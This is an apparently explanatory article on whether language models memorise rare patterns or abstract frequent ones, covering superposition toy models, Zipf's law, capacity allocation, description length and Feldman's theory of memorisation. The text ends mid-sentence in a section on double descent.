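# How the frequency of a pattern in training data affects whether a language model memorises or abstracts it

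## The claim, and what frequency, memorisation and superposition mean

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. As the network processes a passage, each layer stores its intermediate results as a list of numbers called activations. Each number is one dimension, and a large model typically has several thousand dimensions per layer. The training text contains far more patterns that would help with prediction than a layer has dimensions, so the patterns cannot each have their own dimension.

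A standard software licence occurs word for word thousands of times in the training text. The name of a small town's mayor occurs five times. Subject-verb agreement, the rule that makes "the section adds" right and "the section add" wrong, applies in almost every present-tense English sentence. One hypothesis is that frequency determines how a network stores each of these, so that it memorises rare items one by one, in overlapping directions, and turns frequent regularities into abstract features that it reuses.

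*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) states a version of this claim, that frequent patterns occupy the principal directions of a model's representation space and force rare facts into "the noisy residuals". As a mechanism, it proposes that a fact's expected contribution to the training updates is proportional to its share of the text, so a rare fact gives a weak and erratic signal that later updates easily overwrite. The paper is a review that collects these statements from earlier work and runs no experiment of its own to test them.

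### A strong form and a weak form

In its strong form, the hypothesis is that frequency alone determines whether a model memorises or abstracts a pattern. Two patterns with the same count would be stored in the same way, and enough extra occurrences would turn any memorised item into an abstraction. The licence text is an apparent counterexample. It may well be more frequent than some grammatical constructions, yet every copy is identical, and models recite it. Either the strong form is false, or it needs a definition of "frequent" under which a thousand copies of one text do not count as a thousand occurrences.

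The weak form is only that a more frequent pattern is more likely to get an abstract feature, other things being equal. The variety of the pattern's instances, its regularity and the size of the network also matter. The weak form therefore allows exceptions, such as a rare construction that a model learns as a rule or a frequent text that stays memorised. If experimenters raise only the count and hold everything else fixed, a larger proportion of patterns should end up as abstract features. If the proportion stays the same or falls, the weak form is false. It is much harder to refute than the strong form, and correspondingly less informative until someone specifies how large the effect is.

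### Features, directions and overlap

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. The usual assumption, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Several features can then be present at once, and the activations are their weighted sum:

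h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here h is the list of activations, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and used the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They warned against getting attached to this definition.

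A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ, which measures how far h points along that direction. If all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, this returns exactly xᵢ. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. Superposition means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

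For example, a model can represent three features in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers the right answer of 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are active together, both at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU sets the third to 0, but the two active features come out at half their true strength.

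How much this matters depends on sparsity, which is how seldom a feature is active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, any two are active together on one input in 10,000, so an overlap between them seldom does harm. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. "Important" means errors on the feature counted for more in training, and the experimenters set this separately from sparsity. A rare feature can therefore be important in the model, as it can in text,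 where a feature may be absent from nearly every sentence and still matter a great deal when it appears.

The hypothesis mentions only memorising and abstracting, but it should also include the possibility that a network fails to learn a rare pattern. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), networks without superposition represented only the most frequent features, free of interference, and left out the rest.

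Overlap between directions also differs from polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular directions away from the neurons' axes can produce polysemantic neurons without any overlap. They therefore define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error.

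### The long tail

Most things in a large body of text are rare. Zipf's law is the standard description of this pattern for words. *Unzipping Zipf's law* (Lestrade, 2017) gives it as frequency = C / rank, where C is a constant that depends on the text. The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual frequencies of the three most common words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English from 1961, and then gives its predictions for lower ranks.

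| Rank | Word | Actual count | C / rank, with C = 69,971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 69,971 | 69,971 |
| 2 | of | 36,411 | 34,986 |
| 3 | and | 28,852 | 23,324 |
| 100 | – | – | 700 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 70 |
| 10,000 | – | – | 7 |

The law is approximate. For example, "and" occurs about a quarter more often than the formula predicts. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English texts in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, and one version fitted more than 40% of the texts. Word frequencies are still clearly lopsided. According to a figure cited in *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*, 0.3% of distinct English words make up half of all word occurrences. Roughly half of all distinct words occur only once, according to *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025).

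Facts in web text follow roughly the same shape, according to Badhe and colleagues. The very many items that occur only a few times each are called the long tail. A combination can be in the tail even when its parts are common. Their example is text that switches between two languages mid-sentence, since a model may handle both languages well but have been trained on little text that mixes them. Similarly, in the mayor example, the word "mayor" is common and the names of the town and the person may be too, but the link between them is rare.

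### Four quantities that go by the name of frequency

Research on this subject uses "frequency" for at least four quantities, which can vary independently. Repetition, which linguists call token frequency, is the number of times the same item occurs, such as one sentence or one fact in one wording. The licence text is repeated many times. Xu and Yu (2025), in *Representation and Processing of L2 Compositional Multiword Sequences*, illustrate token frequency with the phrases "an attempt to" and "an offer to", which occur 12,299 and 756 times in the same corpus. According to the theories of language learning they draw on, repetition entrenches the particular phrase in a learner's memory.

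Variety, which linguists call type frequency, is the number of distinct instances or wordings in which a pattern occurs. Xu and Yu give 1,700 different phrases that fit the frame "it is … to" and 300 that fit "to be … that". The same theories predict that learners will extend the first frame to new words more readily. Those theories concern people, but *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) reports a similar result for language models, which typically learned a construction better when more varied words filled its slots.

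Repetition and variety can favour opposite answers. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested which noun the language model GPT-J prefers for an invented adjective, "pepulative". Real adjectives in "-lative" have 88 nouns in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness", so variety favours "pepulativity". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so repetition of close neighbours favours "pepulativeness". GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", whereas people, according to the paper, generalise from variety.

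Many studies count exposures, meaning occurrences of an item or fact, and this count mixes the two quantities. The mayor's five exposures might be one sentence copied five times or five sentences by five writers. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the person, place or thing named in a question and the one named in its answer. They found that a model's ability to answer the question is related to that count, but the count alone does not distinguish copies from new wordings.

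The third quantity is a feature's activation share, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. A sparser feature has a smaller share. Activation share depends on the network as well as the text, and it adds up across all the items the feature responds to. If ten thousand different singular nouns occur once each, and one feature for "singular" responds to them all, that feature is active ten thousand times even though no noun is repeated. A feature that responds to many items is necessarily active more often than any one of them occurs, so a correlation between how often features are active and how widely they apply is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may look.

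The last sense of frequency is a task's share of the data mixture, such as the proportion of training tokens that are arithmetic problems. If that share is 1% of 10 billion tokens, the 100 million tokens of arithmetic could be one million tokens repeated a hundred times, or 100 million tokens of distinct problems. The share is the same in both cases, but the repetition and variety differ by a factor of a hundred.

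### What "memorised" and "abstracted" refer to

The hypothesis is about how a model stores knowledge internally, although people usually call knowledge memorised because of how the model behaves. Here, "memorised" means item-specific storage, which is used for only one example or fact. "Abstracted" means a shared feature, which the network reuses across many examples, including ones that were not in its training data. A model's behaviour is imperfect evidence for either.

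The clearest behavioural test of memorisation is whether a model reproduces text verbatim. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, count a passage as memorised when a model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. Much of the natural-language text that passes this test is licences, liturgy and web boilerplate with at least six duplicates in the training text. They call this recitation. But a model can also pass on a sequence such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" by continuing the pattern, without having stored the sequence and even if it never occurred in training. They call this reconstruction. Recollection covers the remaining passages, which are neither much duplicated nor built on such simple templates.

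Rule-like behaviour also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a rule. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, 2021) studied subject-verb agreement in BERT, an earlier model that fills in a blanked-out word instead of predicting the next one. They reasoned that an item-specific learner, which knows only which words have occurred together, should have to guess when a subject and verb never appeared in the same sentence in training, while an ideal rule learner should do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

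BERT fell between the two, much closer to the rule learner. In natural sentences, it chose the wrong verb form for 3.3% of familiar pairs and 8.8% of unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 50%. In nonsense sentences, where the subject is the only clue, the error rates were 15.6% and 17.6%. Word frequency still had a large effect. In the nonsense sentences, BERT erred 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5% of the time when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common. Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT generally applies the rule, but has trouble telling whether an infrequent word is singular or plural, and tends to default to a verb form that is much more common than the alternative.

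Hofmann and colleagues object to this line of inference. For a pattern as regular as agreement, applying a rule and reasoning by analogy from stored examples give the same answers, so success on unfamiliar pairs does not show which one a model uses. They therefore turned to nouns in "-ity" and "-ness", where usage varies. Their best analogy-based model agreed with GPT-J on 69% of invented adjectives in "-ive" and 70% of those in "-ous", while their best rule-based model agreed on 66% of each. The gap is small, and for "-ive" it is not statistically significant. Their case rests as much on their finding that the frequencies of individual words affect GPT-J even in the regular classes. If they are right, a model can generalise well from stored individual examples, and its outputs alone may never show that it does so.

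### Overlap and sharing are separate questions

The hypothesis conflates whether a direction inside a network overlaps other directions with whether it is used for one item or many. The answers to these two questions can combine in four ways. The table below lists candidates for each combination, but these are not findings.

| | Serves one item | Serves many items |
|---|---|---|
| Has a dimension to itself | the much-copied licence text | singular versus plural |
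| Overlaps other directions | the name of the small-town mayor | "mentions a dog" |

The hypothesis fills only two of these cells. It places rare items at the bottom left, where each has its own storage but the storage overlaps. The extreme case is a data-point feature, a direction that a network uses for a single training example. Henighan, Carter and colleagues argue in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) that superposition suits such features well, because two training examples are never present at once and so cannot interfere. The hypothesis places frequent regularities, plausibly including grammatical number, at the top right. A feature active in every other sentence would constantly interfere with any feature that overlapped with it, so there is a case for keeping its direction free of overlap.

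At the top left, a network uses a whole dimension for one item. This seems inefficient unless the item is so frequent that errors on it would add noticeably to the training loss, so the licence text is the most likely example. If it does belong there, it is frequent, free of overlap and memorised, which the strong form of the claim rules out.

The bottom right holds shared features in superposition, and may contain the most features of the four. "Mentions a dog" applies to countless different sentences, including new ones, but is absent from nearly all text, so it is both widely shared and sparse enough to overlap other features with little interference. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found is another example. Their network overlapped five features while learning to recover them from freshly generated inputs, so it had no fixed set of examples to memorise. *Superposition, Memorization,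 and Double Descent* reports that small networks that generalise also use superposition. A direction's overlap with its neighbours is some evidence that the feature is sparse, but does not show how many examples the feature applies to.

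## Theory: when limited capacity favours storing, overlapping or dropping a pattern

A network can drop a pattern, overlap it with others or give it its own dimension. Choosing the best option is an optimisation problem that can be solved exactly in small enough cases. Much of the theory starts from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which produced the pentagon described earlier.

### The toy model

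The input is a list x of n feature strengths. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has one column per feature, and the column is that feature's direction. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, so it reads all the features at once. The bias b adds a constant to each reading. If the network has dropped a feature, the bias can supply the feature's average value as a guess. If features overlap, a slightly negative bias removes small false readings. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average over inputs of

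L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, representing more than m features is never worthwhile, because the interference adds more error than representing the extra features removes. The ReLU can make it worthwhile, because a feature that is active alone then causes no error in features whose directions point away from its own, and sparsity makes inputs with several active features uncommon.

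Training can leave a feature in one of three states. If its column is close to zero, the network has dropped it. Otherwise, its direction either overlaps others or is perpendicular to all of them, which gives it a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes for two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of one feature from a tenth to ten times that of the other, and how often the features were active from every input to one in a hundred. The boundaries between the outcomes were fairly sharp.

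### Two features in one dimension

This case has two features, A and B, and is small enough to work out by hand. A is active with probability p and B with probability q, independently. An active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both features have importance 1.

Suppose the network gives the dimension to A and drops B. It recovers A exactly. Its best guess for B is the mean, q/2, and the expected squared error is then the variance of B:

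q/3 − q²/4

Alternatively, the network can put the two features at opposite ends of the dimension, with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, so that h = A − B. It reads A as ReLU(A − B) and B as ReLU(B − A). If only one feature is active, both readings are right. If both are active, the weaker one comes out as zero and the stronger one comes out too low by the weaker one's strength. Each of the two squared errors is therefore the square of the weaker strength, which averages 1/6 for two uniform values. The two errors add up to 1/3, and the features are active together with probability pq, so the expected cost is

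pq/3

At p = q = 0.01, dropping B gives a loss of about 0.0033, and overlapping gives a loss of about 0.000033, a hundred times less. The losses are equal at p = q = 4/7, or about 0.57, and above that dropping B gives a lower loss than this form of overlap.

Whether overlap is better depends much more on A's frequency than on B's, especially if B is unimportant. When q is small, both losses are nearly proportional to it, and overlap gives the lower loss as long as p is below 1 − 3q/4. If B is rare and has a tenth of A's importance, overlap is better only when A is active on less than about 18% of inputs. At a hundredth of A's importance, the limit is about 2%.

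With more features, B's rarity does matter, because making room for B pushes the other features closer together, and they interfere with one another even when B is inactive. Elhage and colleagues tested this on the pentagon of five equally important features, each initially active on 5% of inputs. The other four features moved away from one feature when it was made more frequent, and moved closer when it was made rarer. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. Importance stayed fixed, so a change in frequency alone can move a feature from being stored with overlap to not being stored, at least in this model.

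The figure of 0.57 comes from comparing only two layouts, and others exist. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the version without biases exactly. When sparsity was low and both features were important, he found a layout in which both point in the same direction with weights of about 0.71, so the network reconstructs each feature as the average of the two. For equally frequent features, this gives exactly the same loss as dropping B and guessing its mean.

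The crossing point also depends on the values an active feature can take. Shi and colleagues consider features that are either on, with probability p, or off. Dropping a feature and reading it as zero gives a loss of p, while overlapping gives 2p², so the two are equal when p is one half. They note that guessing the mean gives a lower loss than guessing zero, and with that guess the crossing point falls to one third. In every version, overlapping gives the lower loss when features are sparse enough.

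The calculation gives a reason for rare features to overlap, but it doesn't distinguish memorisation from abstraction, because the result is the same whether B is "mentions a dog" or a single sentence that occurs equally often. The hypothesis also requires an argument that rare features are item-specific.

### Dividing up a fixed number of dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget that a network divides among features. They define a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it receives, as

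Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, each corner of a pentagon has 2/5, and a dropped feature has 0. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

To minimise loss, the network should divide capacity so that a little more would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature that would still benefit by more than this amount at full capacity gets a whole dimension, and one that would benefit by less even at zero capacity gets none. Sharing requires diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity helps more than the last, the best division gives each feature either a whole dimension or none.

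To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that has to predict a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The deciding quantity is their kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average second power. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally large. When k is above 3, the best division is:

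- a whole dimension if vᵢ > λ
- a share of a dimension if vᵢ lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ
- nothing if vᵢ < 2λ/(k − 1)

The threshold λ depends on how many dimensions there are to divide. When k is 3 or less, no feature shares.

Sparsity raises the kurtosis, k. For a feature that is active with probability p and then uniform between −1 and 1, k is 1.8/p. If features are active half the time, k is 3.6, and only those whose importance is within a factor of about 1.3 below λ overlap. If they are active 1% of the time, k is 180 and the factor is about 90, so a far larger range of features overlaps instead of being stored separately or dropped.

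All the features in this model have the same distribution, so frequency determines how wide the sharing range is, and importance determines where each feature falls. The model therefore cannot show what happens to one rare feature among frequent ones. Scherlis and colleagues conclude that features receive capacity according to their total effect on the loss, which combines their importance and sparsity. Pretraining experiments have since tested a similar ranking based on frequency times usefulness.

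Training also may not find the optimum. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a compressed input of 64 numbers. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but in one, 503 of the features had exactly one neuron of their own, while in others most neurons responded to many features. The loss therefore did not determine how the features were stored, although the study measured the responses of single neurons and not the overlap between directions.

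When Jermyn and colleagues made feature frequencies follow a power law similar to Zipf's, dedicated neurons kept appearing long after the loss had levelled off. The networks were still learning rare features, each of which barely affected the loss. So a feature that looks dropped may be one the network has not learned yet.

### Features that occur together

The calculations so far assume that features are independent and that a ReLU filters out interference between them. How much overlap a layer can tolerate depends on how the features are recovered from its activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares two recovery methods when at most k of N features are active at once. With a linear map, a width of roughly k² log N is enough, and a width growing nearly as k² is necessary. With a search for the sparsest set of features that explains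 the activations, a width of roughly k log(N/k) is enough. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, as long as few are active together.

This ties overlap to frequency, because the average number of active features is the sum of the fractions of tokens on which each feature is active. If 10,000 features are each active on 1% of tokens, about 100 are active on an average token, and if each is active on 0.1%, about 10 are. Ignoring logarithms and constants, that drop reduces the width needed for linear reading about a hundredfold and the width needed for the sparse search about tenfold. A single feature active on half of all tokens adds as much to this average as 500 features active on 0.1% each. These widths guarantee accuracy on every combination of k features, but a trained network only has to do well on average.

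Shi and colleagues show that the choice of decoder matters even for two features at opposite ends of one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers them almost perfectly, whereas the best linear decoder never accounts for more than half of each feature's variance. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to define two kinds of superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if it overlaps others and a linear decoder can still recover it to within a stated error. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

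Linear superposition works when features tend to occur together, because interference can then help. For example, passages that contain "Christmas" often contain "December" too. If the two words' directions partly align, "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas", which is correct when both words are present. Prieto and colleagues studied this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a chunk of Wikipedia text. In one network, "Christmas" on its own gave a reading of only 0.2 where the right answer was 1, and interference from other words improved the reading in 81% of the chunks that contained it. When "December" appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias kept the false reading down, so a network can use both linear superposition and this filtering for the same word.

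Prieto and colleagues then sorted the words in a network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5 for recovery. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. This appears to fit the hypothesis that frequent words share structure while rarer ones are packed in and filtered apart. However, a word with a nearly private direction would also pass the linear test, so the 522 may include words that share very little. The experiment also did not manipulate word frequency, and frequent words may differ from rarer ones in how they co-occur with others.

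The paper does not categorise the remaining 5,405 words, but it describes a tail of words that its autoencoders recovered poorly. Those words still lay near others of related meaning. In a network with only 200 dimensions, for example, words about medicine, astronomy and chemistry formed separate groups even though the network could not yet recover many of them individually. A network may therefore represent an uncommon chemical term as little more than "something to do with chemistry".

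Elhage and colleagues found a simpler version of this in a toy network. When two features usually occurred together and the network had room for only one, it represented their sum and ignored their difference. In both cases limited capacity pushed features into a shared direction, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for rare items. A model may merge rare items with the familiar items they occur with before it stores them separately.

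Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, adds to the pressure to share because it favours linear superposition. To filter features apart, a network needs a direction of roughly unit length for each feature, so the sum of its squared weights grows with the number of features it represents. The ideal linear solution needs a sum equal only to the number of dimensions. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, groups of related words faded as the network widened to 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

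### When a rule is cheaper than a list

The toy models take the features as given. They describe how a network might arrange "singular noun" or "this particular sentence", but not whether it should represent ten thousand nouns separately or find the property they share. Comparing description lengths addresses that choice. The description length is the number of bits needed to write down what a learner has stored, plus the number needed to encode the data using what it has stored. The better option is the one with the smaller total.

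As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rule takes 500 bits to store, each item stored separately takes 10 bits, and the rule and the list of items predict the items equally well. A list of 50 items takes 500 bits, so the rule is shorter than the list once there are more than 50 distinct items. Repeating one item a million times doesn't lengthen the list, so it doesn't favour the rule.

Repetition still matters because a learner can also store nothing and predict the items badly. Suppose this takes 2 extra bits each time an item occurs.

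| Distinct items | Occurrences of each | Store nothing | Store a list | Store a rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 500 | List |
| 40 | 100 | 8,000 | 400 | 500 | List |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 500 | Rule |
| 60 | 1 | 120 | 600 | 500 | Nothing |

The top three rows each have 4,000 occurrences in total. A list takes the least capacity in two of them and a rule takes the least in the other, though a strict version of the hypothesis would treat all three alike. Roughly, the total number of occurrences determines whether a rule is worth the capacity it uses, and the number of distinct items determines whether it uses less than a list. The much-copied software licence belongs in the top row.

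Exceptions reduce the storage that a rule saves. If 150 of 200 items are exceptions that need separate storage, the rule and its exceptions take up 2,000 bits, no less than storing all 200 items individually. Abstracting a pattern may therefore save no space even when the pattern is both frequent and varied.

The example shows the direction of the effect, but its exact numbers should not be expected to hold in a real network. Gradient descent does not explicitly minimise the number of bits used, and it may be slow to find a short rule even when one exists. Storing a long list also has little downside for a network with spare capacity, so the break-even point, if one exists, should be higher in larger networks. The totals above also ignore the rule's advantage on new text, where it applies to items that the list does not cover.

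### Why examples seen once can be worth memorising

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that storing an item that occurs once can improve a learner's performance on future data, even though the counts above give little reason to store it. He considers classification, where a learner sees labelled examples and must label new ones. The data contain many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from a particular angle, with a long tail of rare ones.

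Suppose a subpopulation appears exactly once in a training set of n examples. It could be an outlier so rare that the learner will practically never see it again, making its label pointless to memorise, or it could be an atypical subpopulation with a true frequency of around 1 in n, whose label would help on later examples. One example is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Because atypical subpopulations together make up a substantial part of a long-tailed distribution, a learner has to memorise the outliers as well to achieve low error.

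Feldman turns this into an inequality. On average over the problems in his model,

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ is the expected true frequency of an item that appears exactly once in the training set. He calculates it for 50,000 items that follow Zipf's law and a training set of n = 50,000 examples. Each once-seen example that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error, which is about five times the frequency of the rarest item. Once-seen examples make up about 17% of the training set. A learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

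Feldman's argument applies only to rare items whose labels the learner cannot work out from other examples. The small-town mayor's name is such an item, since no amount of text about other towns reveals it. The argument does not cover a rare plural that follows the usual rule, because a learner could predict that plural without having memorised it.

His definition of memorisation also differs from item-specific storage. He measures how far a learner has memorised an example by how much less likely it is to label that example correctly when trained on the full dataset without it. If the training data contain a thousand copies of the licence text, removing one makes no difference, so the score is near zero however literally the model has stored the text. The link between rarity and memorisation therefore follows partly from the definition itself. Conversely, one memorised photograph may help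 a classifier label every later bird of that kind, so storing it is useful well beyond one example.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later information-theoretic proof that near-optimal learning requires memorising items seen once, but notes that it is unclear how closely the proof's settings resemble typical datasets. Memorising a mislabelled example is unnecessary, and can be harmful, if it belongs to a subpopulation with many correctly labelled examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

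### Predictions and disagreements

Frequency matters in all of these theories, but it never determines on its own whether storage is item-specific or shared. In the toy models, sparse features overlap, and the least important or least frequent are dropped first. The description-length comparison predicts that variety, not repetition, favours a rule. In Feldman's theory, the need to memorise an example depends on whether the rest of the data already gives the answer.

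An experiment could distinguish the toy models from the description-length account by spreading a fixed number of occurrences of a pattern over more distinct instances. The description-length account predicts that the language model will switch from storing a list of instances to storing a rule. The toy models predict no such switch, because they start from a fixed set of features and don't include a choice between a list and a rule.

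The theories also disagree about the rarest items. In the toy models, the best allocation gives no capacity to features that affect the loss too little, whereas Feldman's best learner memorises examples it has seen once. This is partly because their assumptions differ. Feldman's main result puts no limit on storage, and he notes that compressing a model can reduce accuracy on rare subgroups in particular, as would happen if the model dropped their features. The toy networks also had no fixed examples to memorise, and when researchers trained such networks on small fixed datasets, they found features for individual data points. The word experiments of Prieto and colleagues suggest another outcome, in which a rare item takes on the shared features of the items around it. Together, the theories suggest that a rare fact that nothing else predicts is the best candidate for item-specific storage,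 and that a rare word in a familiar context is a much weaker one.

A larger network should have less overlap, since it has more dimensions to divide among items. It should also have more room for long lists, and so less need to replace them with rules. It could then store more items one by one with less overlap between them, which is inconsistent with the original hypothesis that memorised items are the overlapping ones.

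## Experiments on toy networks: storing examples or storing features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* studies the same kind of toy network trained on a fixed set of T examples. The networks described so far had no such set to memorise, but this one can lower its loss by storing either the examples themselves or the features that make them up.

Each example lists the strengths of 10,000 features at a sparsity of 0.999, so an example has ten active features on average. Henighan and colleagues scaled every example to a length of one, made all features equally important and had the network compress each example into two numbers. They used two dimensions so they could draw the result. They chose very sparse features because these produce the most extreme form of the effect. Each network went through its whole training set 50,000 times.

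### Polygons of examples and a pentagon of features

To measure how much of the space each example receives, Henighan and colleagues define the dimensionality of example i as

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the two-number vector that the network computes for example i, ĥᵢ is that vector scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all T examples, including i. This is the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues, applied to examples instead of features. If T examples are evenly spaced around a circle, each scores 2/T.

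When the number of training examples, T, is small, the features' directions are scattered irregularly, but the training examples lie at the corners of a regular polygon with T corners. Each example therefore has its own direction, called a data-point feature, and all T directions share the same two dimensions.

With unlimited numerical precision, this arrangement could store any number of examples, provided that no two share a feature. Suppose they all lie at distance r from the centre. When the network receives example i, its reading for the features of another example j is proportional to r² cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. The largest false readings come from the two neighbouring corners, at an angle of 360°/T. A negative bias can cancel those exactly, and it pushes all the other false readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. The correct reading survives at the right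 strength if

r²(1 − cos(360°/T)) = 1

This gives r ≈ 1.2 for 5 examples and r ≈ 23 for 100. As the polygon gains corners, neighbouring examples become harder to separate, so the network needs larger weights.

When T is large, the network instead stores five features, arranged in a pentagon, and largely ignores the other 9,995. Individual examples no longer have their own directions. They also form a rough pentagon, but only because most of them contain at most one of the five stored features.

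*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* concludes that a network stores data points in superposition when it overfits (fits the training examples at the expense of new ones) and features in superposition when it generalises. The directions overlap in both cases, so you can't tell from overlap whether a network has memorised its data. In terms of the four combinations of overlap and sharing set out earlier, the network moves from overlapping item-specific storage to overlapping shared features as it goes from overfitting to generalising.

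The experiment is also evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. Without deliberate repeats, each example occurs once in a training set of 5 and once in a training set of 20,000, but the network stores it only in the first case. The difference between the two cases is the amount of other data.

In the second case, however, the network generalises only slightly. It has learned real features of the data, but its two dimensions have room for very few of them. Each of the five it learned is active on one example in 1,000, so about 99.5% of examples contain none of them. Each of the 10,000 features accounts for an equal share of the loss, so recovering five perfectly lowers the loss on new examples by at most 0.0005, from about 1.

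### A rise in test loss between the two regimes

Between these extremes, the arrangement is messy, and the loss on new examples rises before it falls as training data is added, which is a form of double descent. Henighan and colleagues trained four networks at each dataset size, each on a different random training set, and the rise appeared in their average loss.

In the original networks, test loss peaked at only about 1.01. A network that always output zeros would score exactly 1, so the networks in the middle did slightly worse than one that had learned nothing. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found test losses of up to 5,000 in the same region. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference.

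The rise in test loss also occurs in networks with more than two dimensions. Henighan and colleagues varied the network's width and the number of examples, and found regions where a wider network or more data increased the test loss. In networks with four dimensions, more passes through the data made the rise larger, and a weight decay of 1.0, a hundred times the usual setting, removed it.

Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent when he changed the loss function or added a ReLU between the layers. In *More findings on maximal data dimension*, he reports that with 1,000 features at a sparsity of 0.99, the rise came at a tenth of the original dataset size. He attributes the shift to the smaller number of features, but he had also made each feature ten times as frequent, and another of Jermyn's experiments suggests that the higher frequency caused the shift.

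### How often a feature has to occur

Henighan and colleagues suggested two explanations for where the switch to features happens. The first was that the polygon of examples breaks down because it needs larger weights as T grows, so a stronger penalty on large weights should make it break down sooner. The second was that a network can learn a feature only after it has occurred several times in different combinations, which would let the network distinguish it from the features it occurred with.

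Jermyn tested both. Changing the weight decay did not move the switch, which is evidence against the first explanation. He then varied the sparsity and plotted the results against T(1 − S), the average number of times each feature occurs in the training set. Networks trained at very different sparsities switched at about the same point on this scale, once each feature had occurred roughly ten times. At a sparsity of 0.999, that means a training set of

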